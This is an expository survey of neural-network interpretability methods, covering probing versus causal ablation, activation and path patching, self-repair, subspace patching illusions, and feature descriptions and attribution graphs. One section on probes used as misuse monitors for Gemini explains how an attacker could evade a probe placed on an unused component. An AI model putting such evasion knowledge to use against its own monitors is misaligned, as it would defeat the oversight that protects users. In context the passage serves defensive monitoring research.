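An activation can also affect a network's output even when a probe reads it poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count shapes. This kind of network splits an image into patches and gathers its answer in a separate summary token. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from a patch containing a shape with over 90% accuracy, but swapping in the activation from an image with a different count no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes on these patches did much worse, yet moving one shape's activation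 from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. Someone choosing layers by probe accuracy would have missed the ones where these patches affected the answer. The study covers only one network and 20 pairs of images, so it does not show how common such mismatches are.

Newer studies find the same gap in other models. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that probes could decode many task variables from a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes, but deleting the probes' directions hurt performance about as much as deleting random directions.

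In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that predicts whether the language model Gemma-2-9B is processing a true statement. They ranked the model's features by their weight in the probe, and again by how much a small change in each would shift the model's answer between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing a few dozen features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. When the researchers ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the first two figures were closer, at 12% and 8.5%. Unlike unit A, the features that ranked high only for the probe therefore had some effect on the model's answers. This evidence suggests that a probe's weights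 are a poor but not useless guide to which features the model uses.

Some researchers look for unused information by probing a model on the trials it gets wrong. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer on 74% of those trials. This suggests that the model had the answer and didn't use it, but *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample to the general inference. In the counterexample, a hypothetical model always gives the same answer, but the score it assigns to the other answer always reveals which one is correct. A probe will be right on all of this model's mistakes, even though the information wasn't lost on the way to the final scores.

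### Whether selective units matter more

Morcos and colleagues tested whether a unit's firing on X is good evidence that the network uses it. If it were, removing the most selective units should do the most damage. They set units to zero one at a time and found a correlation between selectivity and damage of only 0.095 in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. In networks trained on a standard set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage.

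*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argues that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. Suppose a network sorts pictures into 1,000 equally common classes, and removing one unit lowers accuracy only on ambulances, from 80% to 30%. Overall accuracy falls by just 0.05 percentage points. The paper found that a unit's selectivity predicted damage to particular classes reasonably well. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

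Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, asked the same question about 16 much larger models, using a method that neuroscientists use to find brain regions. To find units for reasoning about other minds, they compared activity on ten stories about false beliefs with activity on ten stories about misleading photographs. For mathematics, they compared hard sums with easy ones. Removing the top 1% of units did not hurt performance significantly more than removing random units, and on one mathematics test, removing the least active units did the most harm. Removing the mathematics units even hurt reasoning about other minds more than removing the units picked for that purpose.

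Language models may still have specialised parts. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) picked neurons by attribution, which estimates each neuron's influence on the output, instead of by activity. Removing the neurons picked for language disrupted other language tasks by 20% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the contrast suggests that there were specialised parts to find and that Jamaa and colleagues' method missed them.

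In studies of single units, the damage itself can also be hard to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored the importance of single neurons on two halves of the same data, and the two rankings had a correlation of just 0.06. For groups of about 100 neurons, the correlation was 0.78. If a damage score is mostly noise, selectivity can't correlate strongly with it, however much selective neurons matter. This noise may not affect the smaller image classifiers, but it makes weak correlations in language models hard to interpret.

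### From use to purpose

Even when a network does use what a component carries, the label can misdescribe what the component is for. The features that Tiwari and colleagues' probe shared with the model carried information about truth, and the model used them. It would be natural to call them features for telling the truth. But when the researchers removed 16 of them, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, with no gain in accuracy. In this experiment, at least, the features' effect was to favour the word "True". (The model was under instructions to answer falsely, which makes their purpose harder still to guess.)

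A label can also fit a component that has no purpose. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model label the features, then tested how well the labels predicted the features' activity. In many settings the labels did about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. Training never shaped the random networks, so it can't have selected their features for any function. Random networks can still preserve patterns in the text, which may be enough to make a feature fire reliably on a particular word.

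Heap and colleagues did find that labels performed worse on the random versions of the smallest models than on the trained ones. They also found that features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety of words, while most features in the random networks continued to respond to one word or a few. A label that describes something abstract is therefore better evidence of training than a label like "the word *most*", but it isn't evidence that the network uses the feature.

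A unit that does nothing in the finished network may still have had a purpose earlier in training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that suppressing selectivity during the first passes through the training data impaired learning. This doesn't fit easily with a study by Leavitt and Morcos, described in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). They penalised selectivity in training and concluded that networks do not need to learn it. If the early-training result is right, some selective units resemble the fruit sorter's tint circuit, which helped to lower the error at first and then stopped contributing.

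### Correlations as hypotheses and as monitors

Many people who use these methods would accept these limits, because they never claimed that correlation shows use or purpose. They want to know where to investigate further or to be warned when something is about to happen, and a correlation can be enough for both.

Huang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 XL supports using activity to choose which groups of neurons to test. They replaced the activations of chosen neurons with ones recorded on a different input and checked whether the output changed to match. Neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels did about as well as random neurons on most tasks. Neurons chosen by how well their activity tracked the concept did far better, and in the first layer, the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the effect. Much of the information in the activity was therefore lost when GPT-4 put it into words. They found no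 task on which changing a single neuron was enough to change the output to match.

For the second use, the monitor only has to predict, so the activation pattern it reads doesn't need to cause what it predicts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes that detect when users ask Google's Gemini model for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed probes that Google has since deployed. Their best probes performed about as well as a language model reading the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) adds that a probe can score every token as the model writes and raise an alarm partway through an answer.

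A monitor's correlation needs to hold in the conditions where people rely on it. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and had to design new kinds of probe to fix this. Their methods did little to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor. The toy network shows why a monitor on an unused component may be especially easy to evade. A probe on the unused unit A predicts the output perfectly as long as Z drives both units. If an attacker finds an input that lowers A and leaves B alone, the probe's reading drops but the output doesn't change. An attacker would have to change the output too in order to evade a probe on B.

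## Measuring what a component changes by intervening on it

In the toy network with units A and B, setting each unit to zero showed that only B affects the output. Researchers intervene on real networks in much the same way. For each intervention, they must choose what value to put in the component's place and which other components to let respond to the change.

### Choosing a replacement value

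An ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with an uninformative value. Suppose one number in an attention head's output is usually between 9 and 11, and is 11 on the current prompt. Zero ablation sets it to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average, 10. Resample ablation sets it to the value it had on some other prompt, perhaps 9.

Of the three replacement values, zero is the least typical here, because the number is never near zero when the network runs normally and later components may rely on its being about 10. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used averages instead of zeros for this reason, and because they found zero ablation noisy. Averaging removes only information that varies among the prompts being averaged, so if every prompt contains a person's name, the average still carries the information that there is a name. Resampling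 uses a value that the network actually produces, but the result depends on which prompt the value came from. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) therefore drew replacements from 15 different prompts.

Any of these methods can put the network in a state that no input would produce. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, describe one consequence. Just before a language model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, the model divides by less, and whatever remains in the stream has a larger effect on the logits. They measured this for one head in the small model Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head most supported the correct answer. Removing the head amplified the existing logits on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99%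 with averages and 100% with zeros.

For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct answer's logit even though the head had been supporting that answer. A researcher who looked only at the result would conclude that the head had been lowering the logit. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the divisor at its normal value during the experiment.

### Patching from one prompt into another

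Activation patching gives the experimenter more control over which information to change. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
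3. Measure how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat this for every component of interest.

Both prompts are in English and both ask where a landmark is, so the patch changes only the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead locate the components that carry the language of the prompt. A component may matter to the task even if patching it has no effect in one of these experiments. For example, a component that carries the information that the answer should be a place has the same activation on both English prompts, so swapping the activations changes nothing.

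The result of a patch also depends on its direction. Researchers often compare a clean prompt, on which the model does the task, with a corrupted one, on which it can't. They can copy a corrupted activation into the clean run to see what breaks, or a clean activation into the corrupted run to see what it restores. If a later component needs signals from both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either signal is enough, corrupting only one breaks nothing, and restoring either one brings the behaviour back. So the first kind of patch tests whether an activation is necessary, and the second tests whether it is sufficient, given the state of the rest of the network.

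Researchers usually measure the result as a logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus that of a particular wrong answer. Probabilities are harder to interpret because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A logit difference can also mislead, because it rises even when a patch only lowers the wrong answer's logit, so checking both logits is useful.

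The way researchers corrupt the prompt can also change which components seem important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends replacing words over other methods, and reports tentative evidence that some of those methods make the model behave abnormally. Adding random noise to the prompt's internal representation is a common alternative, but with slightly too little noise, the model can still recover the right answer.

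### Total, direct and indirect effects

When we change a component, the components downstream of it may change too. Let Y be an answer's score, z the component's normal activation and z′ its replacement. Let m stand for the normal activations of all the later components, and m′ for the activations they take once the component is set to z′. Then:

total effect = Y(z, m) − Y(z′, m′)

direct effect = Y(z, m) − Y(z′, m)

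indirect effect = Y(z, m) − Y(z, m′)

The total effect of intervening on a component is the change in the model's output when all later components can respond. The direct effect is the change when the later components are held at their normal activations, and the indirect effect is the change when only the later components' activations are altered, to the values they would take under the intervention. (McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the signs.) Ordinary ablation measures the total effect. To estimate the direct effect on a language model's logits, researchers can take what the component added to the residual stream and pass it through the final normalization and unembedding, with the normalization's divisor held fixed.

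Suppose a component adds 4 to an answer's score and a later one adds −1. When we remove the first, the later one adds 2 instead.

| Condition | First component | Later component | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| First removed, later one free to respond | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| First removed, later one held fixed | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| First kept, later one as it is after the removal | 4 | 2 | 6 |

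The total effect is 3 − 2 = 1, the direct effect is 3 − (−1) = 4, and the indirect effect is 3 − 6 = −3. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the score here is a sum.

The direct effect measures how much of the score comes straight from this component when the network is intact. This is the number needed for an account like Cummins's, which explains what a system can do by what its parts contribute. The total effect measures how much the score would fall without the component, which is what an engineer needs to know before deleting it. An engineer who took the total effect for the component's contribution would credit it with only a quarter of what it adds.

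Neither number measures what training selected the component for. Gradient descent depends on the effects of tiny changes in a weight, including how all later components react. If the later component's output falls steadily as the first one's rises, raising the first from 4 to 4.1 adds 0.1 to the score directly, but the later component's contribution falls by 0.075, so the score rises by only 0.025. If the later component reacts only when the first is missing altogether, the score rises by the full 0.1. The gradient toward strengthening the first component would then be four times as large, although removing it has the same effect in both cases.

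### Tracing a circuit back from the answer

Path patching measures the effect of one component through a chosen route. Wang and colleagues introduced their version to study how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model prefers it to "John" 99.3% of the time. To test the route from one head, the sender, to some later receiver, they did the following:

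1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, saving the activations from both.
2. Run the original again with the sender's output taken from the altered sentence and every other head's output held at its original value.
3. Save the input that the receiver gets in this run.
4. Run the original once more, giving the receiver the saved input and letting everything after it respond. Measure the change in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

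Wang and colleagues started with the final logits as the receiver. Patching the path from three heads in layers 9 and 10 to the logits greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads attended mostly to "Mary", and a separate test showed that they copy whatever name they attend to, so the team called them name movers. Two other heads had the opposite effect, and the team called these negative name movers.

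The name movers would copy "John" just as well, so something has to direct them to "Mary". A head's query determines which tokens it attends to, so the researchers made the name movers' queries the next receiver. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had the largest effects through these queries. When the researchers patched the route from these heads to the name movers, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues named the four heads S-inhibition heads because they reduce later heads' attention to the subject (S) of the sentence. Their attention alone might have suggested that they detect repeated names, since about half of it goes to the second "John".

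The researchers then traced where the S-inhibition heads get their information. They found two heads that attend from the second "John" to the first, and two that attend instead to the word just after the first "John". The latter two depend on heads in earlier layers that pass information from each word to the next.

To find out what the S-inhibition heads pass on, the researchers replaced their outputs with ones from altered sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45 when the new outputs carried information about an unrelated name, and to −0.99 when they carried the wrong position for the first "John". The signal is therefore mostly about where the repeated name first appeared, and only partly about which name it is.

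### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' activations with averages and measured the logit difference again. If F(M) is the average logit difference for the whole model and F(C) is the average for the circuit alone, then

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46

F(M) is 3.56, so the gap is 13% and the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. This figure depends heavily on the layers of ordinary neurons, all of which the researchers left running. The model can't do the task without the ones after the first layer.

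A simpler circuit, which had fewer kinds of attention head and left out the negative name movers, had a gap of only 0.1. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that leaving out components that lower the score can make a partial circuit look complete, so a small gap is weak evidence that researchers have found the whole circuit.

A harder test is to remove the same set of heads, K, from the circuit and from the whole model and see whether performance falls equally:

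incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The difference was small for random sets, but when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The model evidently had ways of doing the task that the circuit did not include.

The circuit helped predict a mistake. If the model relies on finding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while a similar sentence about John gave an error rate of 0.4%. Wang and colleagues note that someone could have thought of this test without knowing about the circuit, but the result supports their account of what the heads do.

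### When later components make up for the loss

Surprisingly, the logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once. Other heads contributed more after the removal, and the researchers called eight of them backup name movers. They guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training so that the network learns to work without them.

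McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. When they removed a whole attention layer while the model recalled facts, a later attention layer often increased its contribution. Late layers of neurons normally lower the score of the model's top answer, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that supported the answer was removed. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

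Compensation is much less regular for individual heads. Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text in several families of models and found that the amount varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the original loss. They estimated that the change in the final divisor accounts for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, so some apparent compensation is a side effect of the arithmetic. They also report that the backup name movers move names in other kinds of text when nothing has been removed, so "backup" describes their role in one task and may be a poor name for what they do generally.

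Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer the simpler explanation that the later components were already opposing the signal, and removing the signal releases that opposition. They studied four language models that judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They moved this signal in steps from its normal value to its value on the opposite statement, instead of removing it outright.

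If the later component in our example behaves this way, reducing the first component's contribution from 4 to 2 should move the later one halfway, from −1 to 0.5. If it is a spare that switches on only when the first is missing, it should stay at −1. Removing the first component completely can't distinguish these possibilities. Of the 81 later directions that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the responses at settings in between fairly well.

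They also tested the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule. This is good evidence that much compensation, though probably not all of it, is a steady opposing force. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares removing retrieval heads entirely with removing only their direct input to selected later heads. Some later heads that suppress copying responded to the loss of direct input, but backup heads responded only to the full removal, which suggests that backup heads react to some wider change in the network.

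Whatever the mechanism, researchers can look for hidden backups by measuring every component twice. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, remove a candidate from the intact model, then remove it again from a model that has already lost the main components:

growth = size of effect with the main components removed − size of effect with them present

The method gives an idle backup a high score and an irrelevant component a score of zero. With GPT-2's three name movers as the main components, it ranked a documented backup above another head about 94% of the time. The best method that looked only at the intact model did so 67% of the time. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not reveal the backups. When Gong and colleagues added the heads they had found to an incomplete circuit, its incompleteness fell by about half, from 0.47 to 0.24.

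### Patches that open an unused route

An intervention can also make a network produce the right answer by a route it doesn't normally use. This is a particular risk when researchers patch only a direction within a component's activations, called a subspace, because there are infinitely many directions to choose from. A method called distributed alignment search finds a direction by training it to have the desired effect on the output.

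Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show the problem in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the activations (x, 0, x), and

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The third unit carries the signal, the first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant: it could affect the output, but it is always 0. On an input of 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1). Patching in the value from an input of 5 along the direction that mixes the first two units equally changes them to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for an input of 5, but the patch does not change the third unit, which normally carries the signal. Instead, it uses the first unit's information that the input was 5 to activate the second.

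Something similar happened in GPT-2 small, where Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the neurons of layer 8 to carry the position of the names in the indirect-object task. Patching this direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, although Wang and colleagues had found no important role for the layer. Patching the whole layer raised the logit difference by 8%. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction shrank from 46.7% to 13.5%. They also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the effect of such a direction is poor evidence that training built anything in the layer.

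In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how the network represents information. They argue that the test for illusions classifies good explanations as illusions. When they removed the part of the third unit's direction that cannot affect the output, patching with the rest moved the toy network's output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

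This objection holds only if we leave the direction shorter after removing part of it. If we restore its length before patching, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction then passes the test too, because a network with a single output has only one direction that affects that output. So the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in the toy network, with or without the correction. It can be more informative in GPT-2, whose neuron layers have hundreds of outputs.

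Wu and colleagues' stronger point is that the layer 8 patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so a component that shifts the logit difference by almost half matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

Abnormal activations alone are not enough reason to reject a patch. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention produce them, but that they are often harmless. In the toy network, setting the first unit to 100 creates a very abnormal state but doesn't change the output, while setting the second to 2 moves the output from 1 to 5. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) similarly points out that the distance between a patched activation and normal ones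 grows in both harmless and harmful cases.

A more useful check is to compare the effect of patching the learned direction with the effect of patching the component's whole activation, which requires no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In layer 8 of GPT-2, one part has an effect of 46.7% and the whole has an effect of −8%, so the rest contributes about −55%.

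Training a direction to have as large an effect as possible favours such parts. In one small model, a direction trained in the usual way moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the training objective to match the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, since every earlier component's output at that position passes through it. Patching along the direction they found there lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, or by 127.5% with the direction's disconnected part removed. The direction closely matched the one that the name movers read. These checks make it a much better candidate than the one in layer 8. But patching the whole stream lowered the logit difference by only 123.6%, so patching along even this direction probably overstates what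 the network does with the information.

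## Describing a feature by what lies downstream of it

Researchers can also use interventions to label a feature by what it changes rather than by the inputs that make it fire. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires mainly on text about business and financial competition, and makes words about war more likely. Someone who saw only the text it fires on would probably call it a business feature. A better description is that it promotes the idea of war in business and social contexts, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

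### Which words a feature promotes

The cheapest way to find a feature's effects is to read them from the weights. A language model's final step gives each token a logit by multiplying the residual stream by that token's own list of output weights. Researchers can apply the same step to the feature's direction alone:

push on a token's logit = feature's direction · token's output weights

The dot means we multiply matching numbers and add the results. Suppose the direction is (2, −1), the output weights for "war" are (3, 1) and those for "peace" are (1, 4). Ignoring the final normalization, the feature pushes "war" up by 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and "peace" down by 2. This method is called vocabulary projection, or the logit lens. It is fast, but it covers only the feature's direct effect on the logits.

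To include indirect effects as well, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on 32 random passages, ran it again with the feature's activation fixed at a high value, and averaged the change in each token's logit. A second language model then wrote a short description of the feature based on the tokens whose logits changed most.

A feature can also affect words that come later in the text. In *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the CircuitLens method has the model generate 15 more tokens after a feature fires most strongly, and estimates how much the feature contributed to each. One feature in the model Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "on" and on certain verbs, but its main effect is to promote phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". In one example, after the text said that a new mechanism "is proposed", the feature contributed to the words "based on" in the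 next sentence. The label "fires on the word *on*" would be accurate but would leave out this effect on later words.

### Testing a description from both ends

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers amplify the feature while the model being studied continues open-ended prompts such as "I think", and do the same with each of two random features. A language model then tries to pick which of the three sets of texts matches the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

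These are the pass rates for features in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream:

| Basis of the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| Change in outputs with the feature raised | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| Activating examples and change in outputs | 67.0% | 61.9% |

As expected, descriptions based on activating examples do better on the input test, and those based on outputs do better on the output test. The differences on the output test are fairly small, however, and descriptions based on activating examples still do much better than guessing. Knowing what makes a feature fire therefore helps somewhat in predicting what it does. Information about outputs also helps in predicting what makes a feature fire, since adding it improved the score on the input test by about ten points.

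The researchers also used information about outputs to find triggers for "dead" features, which had never fired on any text in a large dataset. They wrote new prompts using the words that these features promote, and activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream but only 9% of those in the neuron layers.

They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input one, and for another 23%, the two covered different aspects of the feature and were more complete together. For the remaining 13%, they had no clear relation. These differences are unlikely to come from bad descriptions, because those would usually have failed a test.

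Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found an even larger gap. Among features whose triggers and effects could both be described reliably, the two had different meanings in 70.7% of cases. One feature fires on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". They propose describing each feature as a mapping from its triggers to its effects, in this case from cats to affectionate language. The percentage depends on how different two meanings must be to count as different, but both studies suggest that a single word is a poor label for most features.

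### Choosing features to steer with

Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour by steering needs to know a feature's effects more than its triggers. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features on both. They took the 20 tokens that vocabulary projection ranks highest for a feature. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they raised the feature by ten times the largest feature activation on the prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the model was to say one of the 20:

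output score = P(feature raised) − P(normal run)

P = (1 − token's rank / vocabulary size) × token's probability

Here the token is whichever of the 20 the model ranks highest. A score near 1 means raising the feature makes the model almost certain to output one of the tokens the feature is supposed to promote.

In two sizes of the Gemma 2 model, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in early layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in late layers tended to have the reverse. One early feature fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Raising it a little did nothing, and raising it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A late feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it led the model to continue "She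 saw" with a description of a girl whose hair was a mess.

Discarding features with low output scores roughly doubled how often steered text contained the intended words. This is partly true by construction, because the output score and the measure of success both count the same 20 words. A better test is AxBench, a benchmark that also scores whether steered answers are fluent and follow instructions. When Arad and colleagues ran it, steering scored 0.293 in one layer and 0.387 in another without the filter, and 0.546 and 0.470 with it. The filter therefore multiplied the score by about 1.9 in the first layer and 1.2 in the second. They report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their filtered scores with the benchmark's published results, 0.191 and 0.140. Asking for the concept in the prompt still works much better than steering with the filter, with scores above 1.

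### Following effects through later features

Features in the middle layers scored low on both of Arad and colleagues' measures. These features probably have much of their effect through other features, so a list of words may not describe that effect well. Researchers can instead look at which later features a middle-layer feature affects.

An attribution graph is a map of these effects for one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one as follows:

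1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's neuron layers using features, only a few of which are active at once.
2. Run the model on the prompt, find the active features, and add back whatever the imitation got wrong.
3. Hold the attention patterns and normalization divisors at the values they had in that run. Each feature's direct effect on a later feature is then its activation multiplied by a fixed weight.
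4. Draw an arrow for each effect, and remove the features and arrows that have little influence on the answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. On a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" promoted "Austin". To test this in the model itself, the researchers inhibited the Dallas features. The Texas features weakened, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

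These tests are necessary because the graph describes the imitation, which may work differently from the model. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature in the model. A graph also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can miss the most interesting step. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

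A general label needs connections that hold across many prompts. The obvious candidate is the fixed weight from one feature to another through the residual stream, called a virtual weight. But a model can have millions of features sharing the same stream, and many pairs that are never active together have large virtual weights by accident. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust each weight for how strongly the two features fire together:

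TWERA = (average of a_s × a_t / average of a_t) × V

Here a_s is the activation of the earlier feature (the source), a_t is the activation of the later one (the target), and V is the virtual weight between them. TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. Suppose the source has activations of 4, 4, 0 and 0 on four inputs. One target has activations of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and a virtual weight of 2. Another has activations of 0, 0, 1 and 1 and a virtual weight of 5. The first connection has a TWERA of 4 × 2 = 8. The second has a TWERA of 0, despite its larger weight, because the source is never active when that target is.

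The adjusted measure handles inhibition badly, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. If the second weight were −5, the source might be what stops the target from firing alongside it, but the TWERA would still be 0. Ameisen and colleagues also found that many pairs of features with tiny virtual weights have a high TWERA because the two often fire together. The ranking therefore depends partly on correlations, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that it is sensitive to the dataset.

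### Two features for green

In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) tested whether TWERA helps to tell similar features apart. They asked a model for the colour of grass, and it answered "Green". Two of the features active on this prompt looked almost the same. Both were in the middle layers and fired on the same token, their top activating examples were mostly code involving the colour green, and vocabulary projection showed that both promoted words for green. Yet inhibiting feature B changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting feature A left it unchanged.

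Features A and B feed into quite different features. Feature A's strongest connections, as measured by TWERA, were to features for hex codes, the strings such as "6dbe5b" that programmers use to specify colours. Some of those features predict the next digits of a code. Feature B was connected to features for naming colours in various languages and in code, including one that makes the model more likely to say "green".

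If A helps with hex codes, inhibiting it should change the answer to a question about them. The researchers asked for the hex value of green, and the model normally answered correctly with 00FF00. With A inhibited, it answered 0000FF, which is blue. This is good evidence for the label, because the researchers used it to choose a new question on which A should matter, and A did matter. The evidence would be stronger if they had also shown that inhibiting B does not change the hex answer.

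They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when inhibited. For example, three features seemed related to blue on a question about the colour of a sapphire. Their downstream connections suggested that one was for colours in general, one for the red, green and blue values that make up a colour on a screen, and one for naming blue. The answer changed only when the last one was inhibited.

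The researchers asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be the one that mattered, and varied what information it had. They scored each ranking by where it placed the right feature:

normalized rank = (place of the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A score of 0 means the right feature ranked first, and 1 means it ranked last. Random ranking would average 0.5 for a group of any size, because the right feature would be equally likely to have any rank.

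| Information about each feature | Average normalized rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With activating examples alone, Opus did only slightly better than chance. Adding downstream features helped more than adding promoted words, but the gain was modest. A score of 0.355 means the right feature ranked about 2.4 out of five on average, compared with 2.8 for examples alone and 3 for random ranking.

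The test is also small. If each group counts equally, moving the right feature from last place to first in one group would change the average by 0.1, more than the 0.076 gained by adding downstream features to the examples. The score for activating examples is low partly because the researchers chose groups of features whose examples looked alike. Goel and colleagues call the work preliminary and ask readers to treat it like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

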